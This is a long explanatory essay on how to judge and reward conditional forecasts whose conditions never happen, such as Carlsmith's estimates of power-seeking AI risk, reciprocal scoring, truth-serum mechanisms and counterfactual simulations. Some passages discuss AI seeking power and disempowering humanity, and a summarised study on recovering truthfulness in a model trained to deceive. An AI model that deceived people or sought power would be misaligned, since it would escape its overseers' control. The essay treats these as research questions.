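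The criteria don't cover every flaw in the rationale. It includes the accident's good effect on governments but omits what we would learn from a deadly accident about how dangerous AI is. It also omits the world without an agreement, which includes cases where no accident happened because AI turned out to be fairly safe, so it is not obvious that the risk there should be as high as 29.7%.

Most of these faults suggest that 6.2% is too low, although the risk would be lower if governments slowed the race. The review can't establish the right number. One forecaster might correct all the faults and arrive at 10%, and another at 20%. A third could write a rationale that passes every test and still be wrong, if the future depends on something nobody has thought of.

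### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI risk is a much longer conditional rationale, and many people have reviewed it. It estimates the chance that AI systems will seek power in ways their designers didn't intend and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith announced it, describes the views in it as rough and unstable. The argument has six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones:

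- *Timelines.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans, and understands how power works.
- *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI.
- *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use.
- *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
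- *Disempowerment.* The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- *Catastrophe.* This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, invited reviews from philosophers, AI researchers and others. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from superforecasters, and Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers' column below gives the median estimates of the ten invited reviewers who gave plain figures for at least five premises. The last column gives the chance, on Carlsmith's numbers, that all the earlier premises come true, which must happen before the premise can be tested.

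| Premise | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters | Chance of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 64% | 25% | 21% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 5% | 14% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figures give a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, double Carlsmith's 21%. But if those premises do hold, the superforecasters' remaining figures imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, while Carlsmith's imply about 25%. This fiftyfold difference comes entirely from the later premises, which are the least likely to be tested. If alignment turns out to be easy, nobody will learn whether 5% or 40% was the better forecast of disempowerment.

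Carlsmith conditions each premise on all the earlier ones, which avoids a mistake that Hendrickson calls the fallacy of counterfactual transitivity. His example is Reinhard Gehlen, who led Nazi intelligence work on the Eastern Front and later worked for the West against the Soviet Union. If Gehlen had not been a Nazi, he would not have had the wartime job. If he had not had that job, he would probably not have ended up supporting NATO's operations. It doesn't follow that a Gehlen who had never been a Nazi would not have supported NATO, because the claim about the job assumes he was still a Nazi but did something else in the war. Similarly, a forecaster reasoning from C to D to U can't combine P(D|C) with P(U|D), but needs the probability of U given both C and D.

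Estimates for each premise also show disagreements that an overall figure would hide. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave the Timelines premise 10% and High-impact failures 95%. The engineer gave them 90% and 10%, expecting early accidents and feedback to let people correct the problem in time. If the AI that Carlsmith describes arrives, Wallace's other figures imply a risk of about 17% (counting disempowerment as a catastrophe, since Wallace gave no figure for the last premise), and the engineer's imply 2.5%. A reviewer who wants to know whom to trust in that case should ignore the matching 2% and examine whether early accidents usually lead people to fix a technology.

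Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for understanding how power works, could have two definitions. In separate questions, the superforecasters also gave artificial general intelligence only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half of what they gave the AI in the Timelines premise. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Judging the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a matter of ethics, and a good forecasting record doesn't particularly qualify someone to do it.

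Carlsmith read the superforecasters' written arguments and moved only a little towards their 1% overall estimate, because most of the arguments did not persuade him and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He also suggests that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in how much weight to give each consideration, and that a written argument may show little of this. Two people can list the same five reasons and differ tenfold in their estimates, and the better forecaster's rationale might look no better than the other's.

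### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Of the reviewers, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed most with Carlsmith's low estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares shortened the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Even that seemed slightly too low to Soares, partly because of what critics call the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

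Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, named the fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher there, summarises Yudkowsky's three complaints. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. They forget other ways to reach the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

An invented example shows how the first mistake works. Suppose there is an even chance that governments are competent. A dangerous project must get past three safeguards, and it has a 20% chance of passing each one if governments are competent and an 80% chance if they are not. Each safeguard considered separately has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the project passes one safeguard, that is evidence that governments are incompetent, so its chance of passing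 the second rises to 68%, and its chance of then passing the third rises to 76%. The correct probability of passing all three is 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%, more than twice 12.5%.

Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reached a 2.6% risk by multiplying five stages:

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
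| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods make them safe | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and argued that the estimates avoided it because each one explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. People also make the opposite error, finding a detailed story convincing because they forget to multiply the probabilities of its parts. Harms answers that saying "I am conditioning" is easier than doing it. The two 70% figures are a good place to check whether the estimates really are conditional. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, so the more sophisticated methods should look less promising. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the overall risk to 5.2%.

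Another objection concerns the structure of the argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe, with one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough. In his comments on the report, Soares mentions disasters that Carlsmith's premises don't cover, such as someone accidentally deploying a dangerous system that never looked attractive to use. Carlsmith suggests another, in which alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. A reviewer can't find this fault by checking the premises one at a time, because each may be reasonable.

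But chains can also exaggerate a risk. Harms gives the example of someone who divides humanity's survival into a hundred years and, knowing little about any of them, gives each a 99% chance. Multiplying these leaves only a 37% chance of survival. Harms means this as a warning against vague guesses at each stage, but it also shows that a chain lowers the estimated probability of whatever outcome the forecaster breaks into stages, whether catastrophe or survival.

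Good Judgment's survey tried to detect the problem by asking forecasters whether their direct estimate of the risk differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises. Comparing group medians can mislead. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, while their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, which looks like the fallacy. Among the ten invited reviewers, however, the medians multiply to about 10%, and the median overall estimate was below 3%. The comparison is more informative for a single person. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared Soares's worry about chains, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% and put the overall risk at 65%. A reviewer could ask Kokotajlo where the other 21 points come from, and whether they belong to scenarios that the six premises leave out.

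### Hindsight, loyalty and disagreement

All of this assumes that reviewers judge fairly. After listing the theories scholars had used to support their counterfactuals, Tetlock and Belkin found it "disturbing" that each school of thought could have its own favourite set of counterfactuals. Virmajoki doesn't share this worry and would map the histories each theory allows. Such a map is useful for planning, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which school's forecast deserves the better mark.

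Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that good forecasters are willing to engage in "self-subverting" thought, a phrase he borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman. For example, a liberal who disliked Ronald Reagan could admit that the Soviet Union might have survived if Reagan had not been president, and a conservative admirer could admit that it might have collapsed anyway. A similar test could help to choose reviewers. Before judging a rationale about a training pause, a reviewer who favours a pause could describe a plausible way for one to increase the risk, and an opponent could describe how one might have prevented a disaster. Reviewers who can't do this will probably judge rationales by their conclusions rather than their reasoning.

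In the decade after 1996, Tetlock became less hopeful that good rules would be enough, because experts' politics and habits of thought affected how they applied the rules. The excuses experts made after their forecasts failed are one example. The rules leave room for this because a sceptic and a worrier who accept different theories about AI can both apply "fit with theory" conscientiously to the same rationale and reach opposite verdicts.

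Hindsight is a particular danger for void branches, since a reviewer who reads the rationale in 2031 knows that C never happened. Hendrickson notes that psychologists have found that people tend to see past events as more inevitable than they were. C and every route to it will therefore look less plausible than they did in 2026. A reviewer who applies the rule about minimal rewriting may then penalize the forecaster for taking seriously a condition that once had a 40% chance.

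Hendrickson thinks that working through alternative histories is a good antidote, but a talk by Tetlock gives some reason for doubt. Tetlock says that when ordinary people think about the many accidents that led them to meet their partner, they become more convinced that the meeting was fated, while superforecasters who do the same accept that they could easily have married someone else. Romance may be a special case, but just telling reviewers to imagine how things might have gone differently could backfire.

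A much simpler remedy is for reviewers to grade the rationales for both branches before anybody knows whether C will happen, and to seal the grades. When one branch comes about, researchers could check whether the forecasts with better grades on that branch also had better Brier scores. If they did, there would be some reason to trust the same reviewers' grades on the void branch, though less where the condition was very unusual.

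Researchers would also need to know whether different reviewers give similar grades. A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If two reviewers each pass 80% of rationales at random, they will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If they actually agree on 74%, their Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they get from chance to perfect agreement, is only 0.19. There seems to be no published figure of this kind for rationales about void branches. The invited reviews of Carlsmith's report are not encouraging, since reviewers who had read the same argument gave estimates for Alignment difficulty from 0.1% to 80%. But they were estimating probabilities, and reviewers might agree that a rationale is careful while disagreeing with its number. Agreement wouldn't prove much either if all the reviewers belonged to the same school of thought.

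### Rating machine forecasters' reasoning

AI forecasters make it possible to study rationales on a larger scale, because they write one for every question and can repeat the exercise. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes work by FutureSearch, which builds such systems. The company gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 and a fixed archive of web pages collected at the time, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The best agent built on a single model used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. FutureSearch then built a more accurate system, with a Brier score of 0.119 against 0.130 for the Opus agent on the questions that both answered.

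Liptay and colleagues had a language model read each rationale and rank ten habits of good forecasting by how prominent they were in it. The habits come from Tetlock's earlier research, and training people in them had improved accuracy by 6% to 12% in a randomised trial. The table shows how often some of these habits ranked in a rationale's top three.

| Habit | More accurate system | Opus 4.6 agent |
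|---|---|---|
| Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% |
| Considering wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Searching for information | 38.0% | 94.3% |

These differences are large, but a ranking by prominence partly measures how a rationale is written. FutureSearch had designed a structure for its own system's rationales that the other agents lacked. Human experts judged the comparison unrealistic for the information-search habit, and Liptay and colleagues left that habit out of their main chart. A forecaster who knew about the ranking could also, without thinking any harder, add a paragraph on why the forecast might be wrong.

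The human part of the study is closer to what judging a void branch requires. Expert forecasters examined the Opus agent's reasoning on 130 questions, chosen because the agent had done badly in absolute terms or compared with the better system. They judged most of the forecasts to be high quality and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. So even among a good forecaster's worst results, fewer than one in five had reasoning the experts considered seriously wrong.

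One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would hold a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The Opus agent gave 72%, based largely on a union leader's promise that there would be "no going back". The better system gave 30%, because negotiations were making progress and the union usually allowed the government some time after suspending a strike. The two sides reached an agreement and no such strike took place. The experts could attribute the agent's error to more than bad luck, because the better system had taken the warning signs into account without access to the result.

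This comparison reduces hindsight but doesn't remove it, because FutureSearch used the outcomes to choose which forecasts the experts would read. Liptay and colleagues also ran the agent again and kept only the errors it repeated. This shows that the agent's mistakes were stable, but it doesn't show that another panel of experts would have found the same 24 errors.

One of the errors they describe is especially relevant to conditional forecasts. The agent sometimes relied too strictly on past frequencies even though something had disrupted the process behind them. An unusual condition is such a disruption. A forecaster makes the same mistake by using the record of years without a treaty to estimate the risk after an unprecedented one. A reviewer can see this mistake in the rationale even if the treaty never happens.

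All of FutureSearch's questions had known answers, so the study doesn't cover branches that never happened. Neither does the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model given the reasoning behind forecasts corrected them far better than one given only the numbers. Both studies suggest that rationales contain useful information about accuracy, at least on questions that resolve within months. To extend the work to conditional pairs, FutureSearch could ask its agents for rationales on both branches and have the experts grade them before the condition resolves. A later panel could use the archive of web pages to repeat the grading with only the information available at the time, though its members would have to avoid learning, or be able to forget, which branch had happened.

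## Can other forecasters' answers stand in for the missing outcome?

Even if reviewers grade the rationale for a void branch, the forecast itself still has no score, so a forecaster who thought hard about it earns no more than one who guessed. Economists have suggested replacing the missing outcome with other people's answers to the same question, which are always available. An organiser can calculate such a score as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the condition or for 2100, so someone who forecasts extinction can be paid before any extinction occurs.

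### Predicting another team's median

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, an organiser splits people with good forecasting records into two teams that have no contact. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from it. Suppose the question is how likely an AI catastrophe would be if METR reported an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the other team's median is 8%. The penalty for answering 38% is then 0.3² = 0.09, even if METR never reports such an AI. Under ordinary scoring, being 30 points off would add 0.0009 to the expected penalty if the report is 1% likely.

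People who try to match one another's guesses won't necessarily arrive at the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an *equilibrium*, because nobody gains by changing their answer if the others keep theirs.

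The lazy equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one person, say Anna, always does the work, and believes that people who do the work will reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. Astral Codex Ten describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people can converge on without communicating.

Forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. Suppose someone believes the risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. They should report (10 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2.8%. The model predicts honest reports only because it assumes everyone's evidence is an unbiased guide to the truth. Someone whose evidence points to 10% then expects other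 people's evidence to average 10% too, so they have no reason to adjust their answer.

A forecaster may also be tempted to ignore private knowledge, such as an important article in an obscure language, because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend countering this with large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one reader can't move the team's median without persuading teammates. Organisers can keep team membership anonymous or score people against several teams to prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

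### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions due to resolve at the end of the month, on subjects such as the temperature in Sydney, the level of the US stock market and new COVID-19 cases in India. They recruited 1,479 people through the survey site Prolific and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers.

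The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the "Brier" group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the forecasts closest to those of 17 superforecasters, and in the control group, they went to the winners of a lottery. The researchers measured accuracy as the squared distance between a person's central forecast and the true figure, rescaled so that the control group's average was zero. A second measure used five points on each person's range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Lower scores are better on both measures.

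| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecast, the reciprocal group clearly beat the control group (p = 0.001) and was statistically indistinguishable from the Brier group (p = 0.40). On the whole range, it did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). That difference may not mean much, because the whole-range measure penalises people for expressing uncertainty by adding up the squared distances of all five points from the outcome. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two.

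The result is encouraging, but the design gave participants unusually strong reasons to be honest. Everyone in the reciprocal group was predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, so the experiment didn't have two groups predicting each other, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. The instructions also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and they seem to have followed this advice. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. The superforecasters were competing to match the real outcomes, an incentive no panel could have on a branch whose condition never comes about.

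### Thirteen pandemic policies

A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then made a separate prediction for each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, supposing that the whole country adopted it immediately and everything else stayed the same. This wording makes the target P(U|do(C)), the effect of imposing a policy.

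The forecasters expected a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent about 27,500 deaths in 2020, a federal mask mandate 20,750, and a $20 billion vaccine prize none. They expected the order, the mandate and free masks together to prevent 48,000 deaths, fewer than the 64,750 they got by adding their separate estimates for the three, so they had allowed for overlap.

With no outcomes to check the forecasts against, Karger and colleagues compared the two teams' rankings of the policies, which had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that a second team would probably have given similar advice, but it is weak evidence that the advice was good, because the organisers had paid the teams to agree and both could read the same published models.

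Later research on real policies gave the forecasters mixed support. A study of 114 regions of Europe found that banning large gatherings was among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than many of the orders and recommendations that American governments issued.

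The forecasts of deaths without any new policy did have outcomes, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,000, but 317,000 had died by the end of September. The forecasters had put only about a 5% chance on more than 300,000. Anyone who had foreseen the true figure for 2021 would have lost money by reporting it, because the prize depended on a median that was far too low. Part of this error may cancel out in the estimates of lives saved, which are differences between two forecasts, but a policy can also save more lives in a worse epidemic.

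Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and their answers differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. The most common reason they gave was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

### A market that settles itself

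*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a later trader in place of another team. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and submit their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The final forecast serves as the outcome for everyone except the last few traders, who receive a flat fee.

Suppose the market stands at 10%, a trader moves it to 20%, and it later closes at 30%. The trader earns 0.3 × ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.7 × ln(0.80/0.90), or about 0.13. If it had closed at 10%, the trader would have lost about 0.04. Someone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing. This discourages the equilibrium in which nobody contributes information, because that market pays only the flat fees.

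The final trader's forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because that trader has seen the most information. But that information includes the early forecasts, so an early trader might exaggerate to push later forecasts in the same direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence fades as independent information builds up. If each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, their formula guarantees that a false report moves the expected final forecast less than one percentage point from the early trader's own belief once the final trader has at least 45 clues that the early trader lacks.

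The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that their clues are independent given the truth. Neither assumption fits AI risk. The concerned forecaster and the sceptic start from very different beliefs, and 45 people who have all read Carlsmith's report don't have 45 independent clues. Srinivasan and colleagues' design is theoretical, and they describe the experimental evidence on related mechanisms as limited and mixed.

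### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

An older idea tries to remove the pull towards consensus. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The scoring then favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people say that a METR finding would make catastrophe likely, and the group had predicted 20%, each of them earns ln(30/20) = 0.41, while those who disagree earn ln(70/80) = −0.13. (A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.)

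This method can favour honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do. Someone with a minority view can therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec shows that, under its assumptions, truthful answers earn the highest expected score even for people who know they are in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the truth serum by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, and the truth serum heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. That is good evidence that it can detect pretence. But forecasters who sincerely share a false belief about AI aren't pretending, and the truth serum would reward them for reporting it.

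### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a review updated in 2025, Lehmann covers more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak". Most are too complicated for participants to see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive has no effect. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, but describes the experiments on reciprocal scoring as very promising.

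A newer experiment in the review, especially relevant to AI risk, compared several ways of rewarding forecasts of low-probability events (Atanasov et al., 2025). One method, *proxy scoring*, treats a combination of other people's forecasts as if it were the outcome. It made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them, and it did about as well as Brier scoring.

Language models make larger tests possible. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps an "expert" model predict what other models will answer. If reading the first model's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer from 20% to 40%, the first model scores ln(40/20) = 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps score.

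Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had been trained to deceive. This recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. The scores also identified honest models when the size gap between the expert and the model being scored was more than a hundredfold. By contrast, a language model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

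These results concern questions with known answers, where the main danger was deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed model has an advantage because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. That may help when at least one participant knows the answer. But models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake, in which case one model's mistake predicts another's well. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool can compensate for differences in starting beliefs, but variety doesn't help if the whole pool is biased in the same direction.

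### Whose median?

After the eight-week adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median risk of existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A newcomer who answers 20% gets a perfect reciprocal score against the concerned group and a penalty of about 0.04 against the sceptics, while one who answers 0.12% gets the reverse. The organiser's choice of reference group therefore largely determines which answer counts as accurate. The same problem affects the void branches, since the concerned group's median risk would be 25% and the sceptics' 1% if METR made its finding.

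Combining the groups doesn't help much. Suppose the reference group consists of 11 concerned people and 10 sceptics, and every concerned person gives a higher figure than every sceptic. The median is then the forecast of the least worried concerned person. If a sceptic replaces one concerned person, the median becomes the forecast of the most worried sceptic. One person's decision not to take part could therefore change the "correct" answer by a factor of several.

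The disagreement also undermines the assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same number. Both groups had put in dozens of hours, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 160. Bob and Charlie can't count on matching Anna by working hard if they don't know which group she agrees with.

Defenders of reciprocal scoring reply that organisers can choose the reference group by its track record. Karger and colleagues rely on superforecasters because a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people who have been well calibrated on many subjects. This is a good answer for questions about a pandemic. But most of the sceptics in FRI's study were superforecasters, so choosing the reference group by tournament record comes close to choosing the sceptics' answer. Those records also come mostly from short-term questions, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts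 about 2100.

Their other, stronger reply is that without some substitute for the outcome, a forecaster has nothing at stake on a void branch, and even an imperfect prize may persuade them to do the research. The first experiment supports this, because the reciprocal group spent longer than the control group and was more accurate. An organiser could use such a prize to encourage research without treating the reference median as the truth.

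Karger and colleagues also discuss a variant, from work by Scoblic and others on policy towards China, in which forecasters predict what each school of thought would say, so there is no need to choose a single reference group. For a METR finding, they would get one score for predicting the concerned group's 25% and another for predicting the sceptics' 1%. These scores would show who understands both groups' reasoning about the branch, which would help in choosing whom to consult. However, someone could predict both groups' answers perfectly without knowing which group is right.

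### The 2022 plan for existential-risk tournaments

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose tournaments that score forecasters against both real outcomes, which they call the "gold standard", and other people's judgements, the "silver standard". Whenever organisers ask a question that won't resolve for years, they would also ask forecasters to predict another team's median answer (*shadowing*). As the early questions resolve, researchers can see whether people who are good at predicting forecasts are also good at predicting events. With conditional pairs, they could make the same comparison on the branch whose condition comes about before relying on reciprocal scores for the other.

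The plan also scores question quality with an *Evidence Ratio*, which is the gap between a panel's average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical spread of opinion within a branch. If the average risk is 20% when a condition happens and 8% when it doesn't, and the standard deviation within each branch is six percentage points, the ratio is 12/6 = 2. If everyone makes the same mistake on a question, the spread is small and the ratio can be high. The formula also ignores how likely the condition is, and the plan includes only an instruction to teams to avoid very improbable events. When McCaslin and colleagues later tested conditional trees, they used VOI, which includes that probability.

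An explanation earns points by improving other people's forecasts. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 50% after reading one. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation earns 0.24. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and the explanation loses 0.16. This scoring would penalise a persuasive but misleading writer, but only on questions that resolve. If a forecast's condition never comes about, researchers could learn at most whether the same writer's explanations had helped readers on other questions.

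In the final stage, teams predict each other's estimates of how much a policy would reduce a risk if governments adopted it immediately. No outcomes are available to check these estimates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They hope the questions and explanations selected in the earlier stages will make such errors less likely. For illustration, they suppose ordinary expert advice cuts a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, and all four stages together would cut it to 5.7%, but they call these figures guesswork.

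The 2022 tournament carried out part of the plan by rewarding participants for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. Their forecasts remained far apart after four months of discussion, whereas the pandemic teams had produced similar rankings in two weeks without any contact.

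## Can simulated or replayed histories show who reasons well about other branches?

In a computer simulation, a researcher can produce the outcome of a void branch, for which other forecasters' opinions are only a substitute. Suppose two countries in a strategy game never sign a treaty. A forecast of the chance of war if they had signed would be void in the real world, but the researcher can load a copy of the game saved before the decision, make the countries sign, and run the game forward to see whether war breaks out.

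A single run might be a fluke, so the researcher repeats it with different random numbers. If war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 runs with the treaty, the chance of war given the treaty, p, is about 30%. Someone whose forecast, q, was 60% was 30 points too high, and the (q − p)² formula gives a penalty of 0.09. Counting the wars is like counting the spotted balls in Edgington's bag. Enough runs give a good estimate of p in a simulation, which nobody can get for AI risk.

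A simulator can also separate the two meanings of "if". The researcher can estimate what to expect on learning of a treaty by letting the game run many times without interfering and counting wars only in the runs where the countries signed a treaty by themselves. To estimate what imposing a treaty would do, the researcher makes them sign in every copy. Running copies without a treaty as well shows how much difference the treaty makes, which the researcher can compare with the difference a forecaster expected.

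### The FOCUS programme

IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded DAGGRE and SciCast, built a research programme on this idea. When intelligence agencies draw lessons from their failures, each lesson assumes something about what would have happened otherwise. A review might conclude, for example, that analysts would have avoided a mistake by double-checking their assumptions. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that hardly any research had measured the accuracy of such claims, so there was little evidence that agencies were learning the right lessons. The programme looked for ways to make the claims more reliable. Nobody can rerun real history, so IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

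According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Tetlock, his colleague Barbara Mellers and some of the superforecasters had formed one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project 2.0. Tetlock described the work in a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Computer players competed in a game of Civilization V, in which rival civilisations fight for territory and power. Forecasters read a "world report" on how the game had gone, then estimated how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. IARPA barred machine learning because an AI system could have played the game millions of times and learned the answers. Like analysts studying real events, the teams couldn't rerun the game themselves.

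Tetlock had more or less assumed that good players would forecast well, but some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. He thought the best forecasters would combine strategic sense with statistical reasoning and some doubt about their own strategic sense. This was an impression from unfinished research, but it is some reason not to assume that the people who know most about AI are the best judges of what would follow from an unlikely event.

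Another team developed a method called RAMPAGE, described in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021). Analysts gather and assess information, think of several paths events could take, lay the problem out visually, reason through each path and only then make a forecast. This should help with the mistake in the earlier treaty example, where a forecaster imagined only the most likely route to the condition. The team made five versions of RAMPAGE, each for a different set of challenges.

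IARPA says FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary contains no accuracy figures, and there seems to be no public comparison of the teams' methods. The most detailed result available comes from a conference poster by members of a team that included Kairos Research and Raytheon BBN.

### Does accuracy about real events carry over?

Conditional forecasts can't be scored when their conditions never come about, so it seems natural to trust the forecasters who did best on what really happened. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues tested something close to this in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. They trained people for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and for another three hours on an analysis method called IMPACT. The participants then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered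 18 questions, six on each of three counterfactual scenarios.

IMPACT has three steps. Participants first studied what had happened in the original game and in similar cases. They then drew up a causal model with at least five factors, marked the direction and strength of each, and made an initial forecast. Finally, they discussed their disagreements with teammates and revised the forecast.

Widmer and colleagues then tried several ways of combining three people's forecasts into a team answer. The table shows how much each method changed the team's error compared with weighting everyone equally. Negative numbers are improvements.

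| Method of combining forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Using each person's initial and revised forecasts | −0.0066 |
| More weight for following the IMPACT process | −0.0052 |
| More weight for taking part in discussion | −0.0047 |
| More weight for numeracy and reflective thinking | −0.0023 |
| More weight for confidence in one's own answers | −0.0009 |
| More weight for accuracy about the original game | +0.0019 |
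| More weight for people whose teammates had confidence in them | +0.0034 |

Giving more weight to people who were accurate about what really happened made the team's answers slightly worse. If that held generally, it would count against judging void forecasts by a forecaster's record on scored ones. But Widmer and colleagues don't explain how they measured this accuracy. Participants had to look up values from the original game in the first step of IMPACT, so the measure may partly reflect how carefully they read the background material rather than how well they could forecast.

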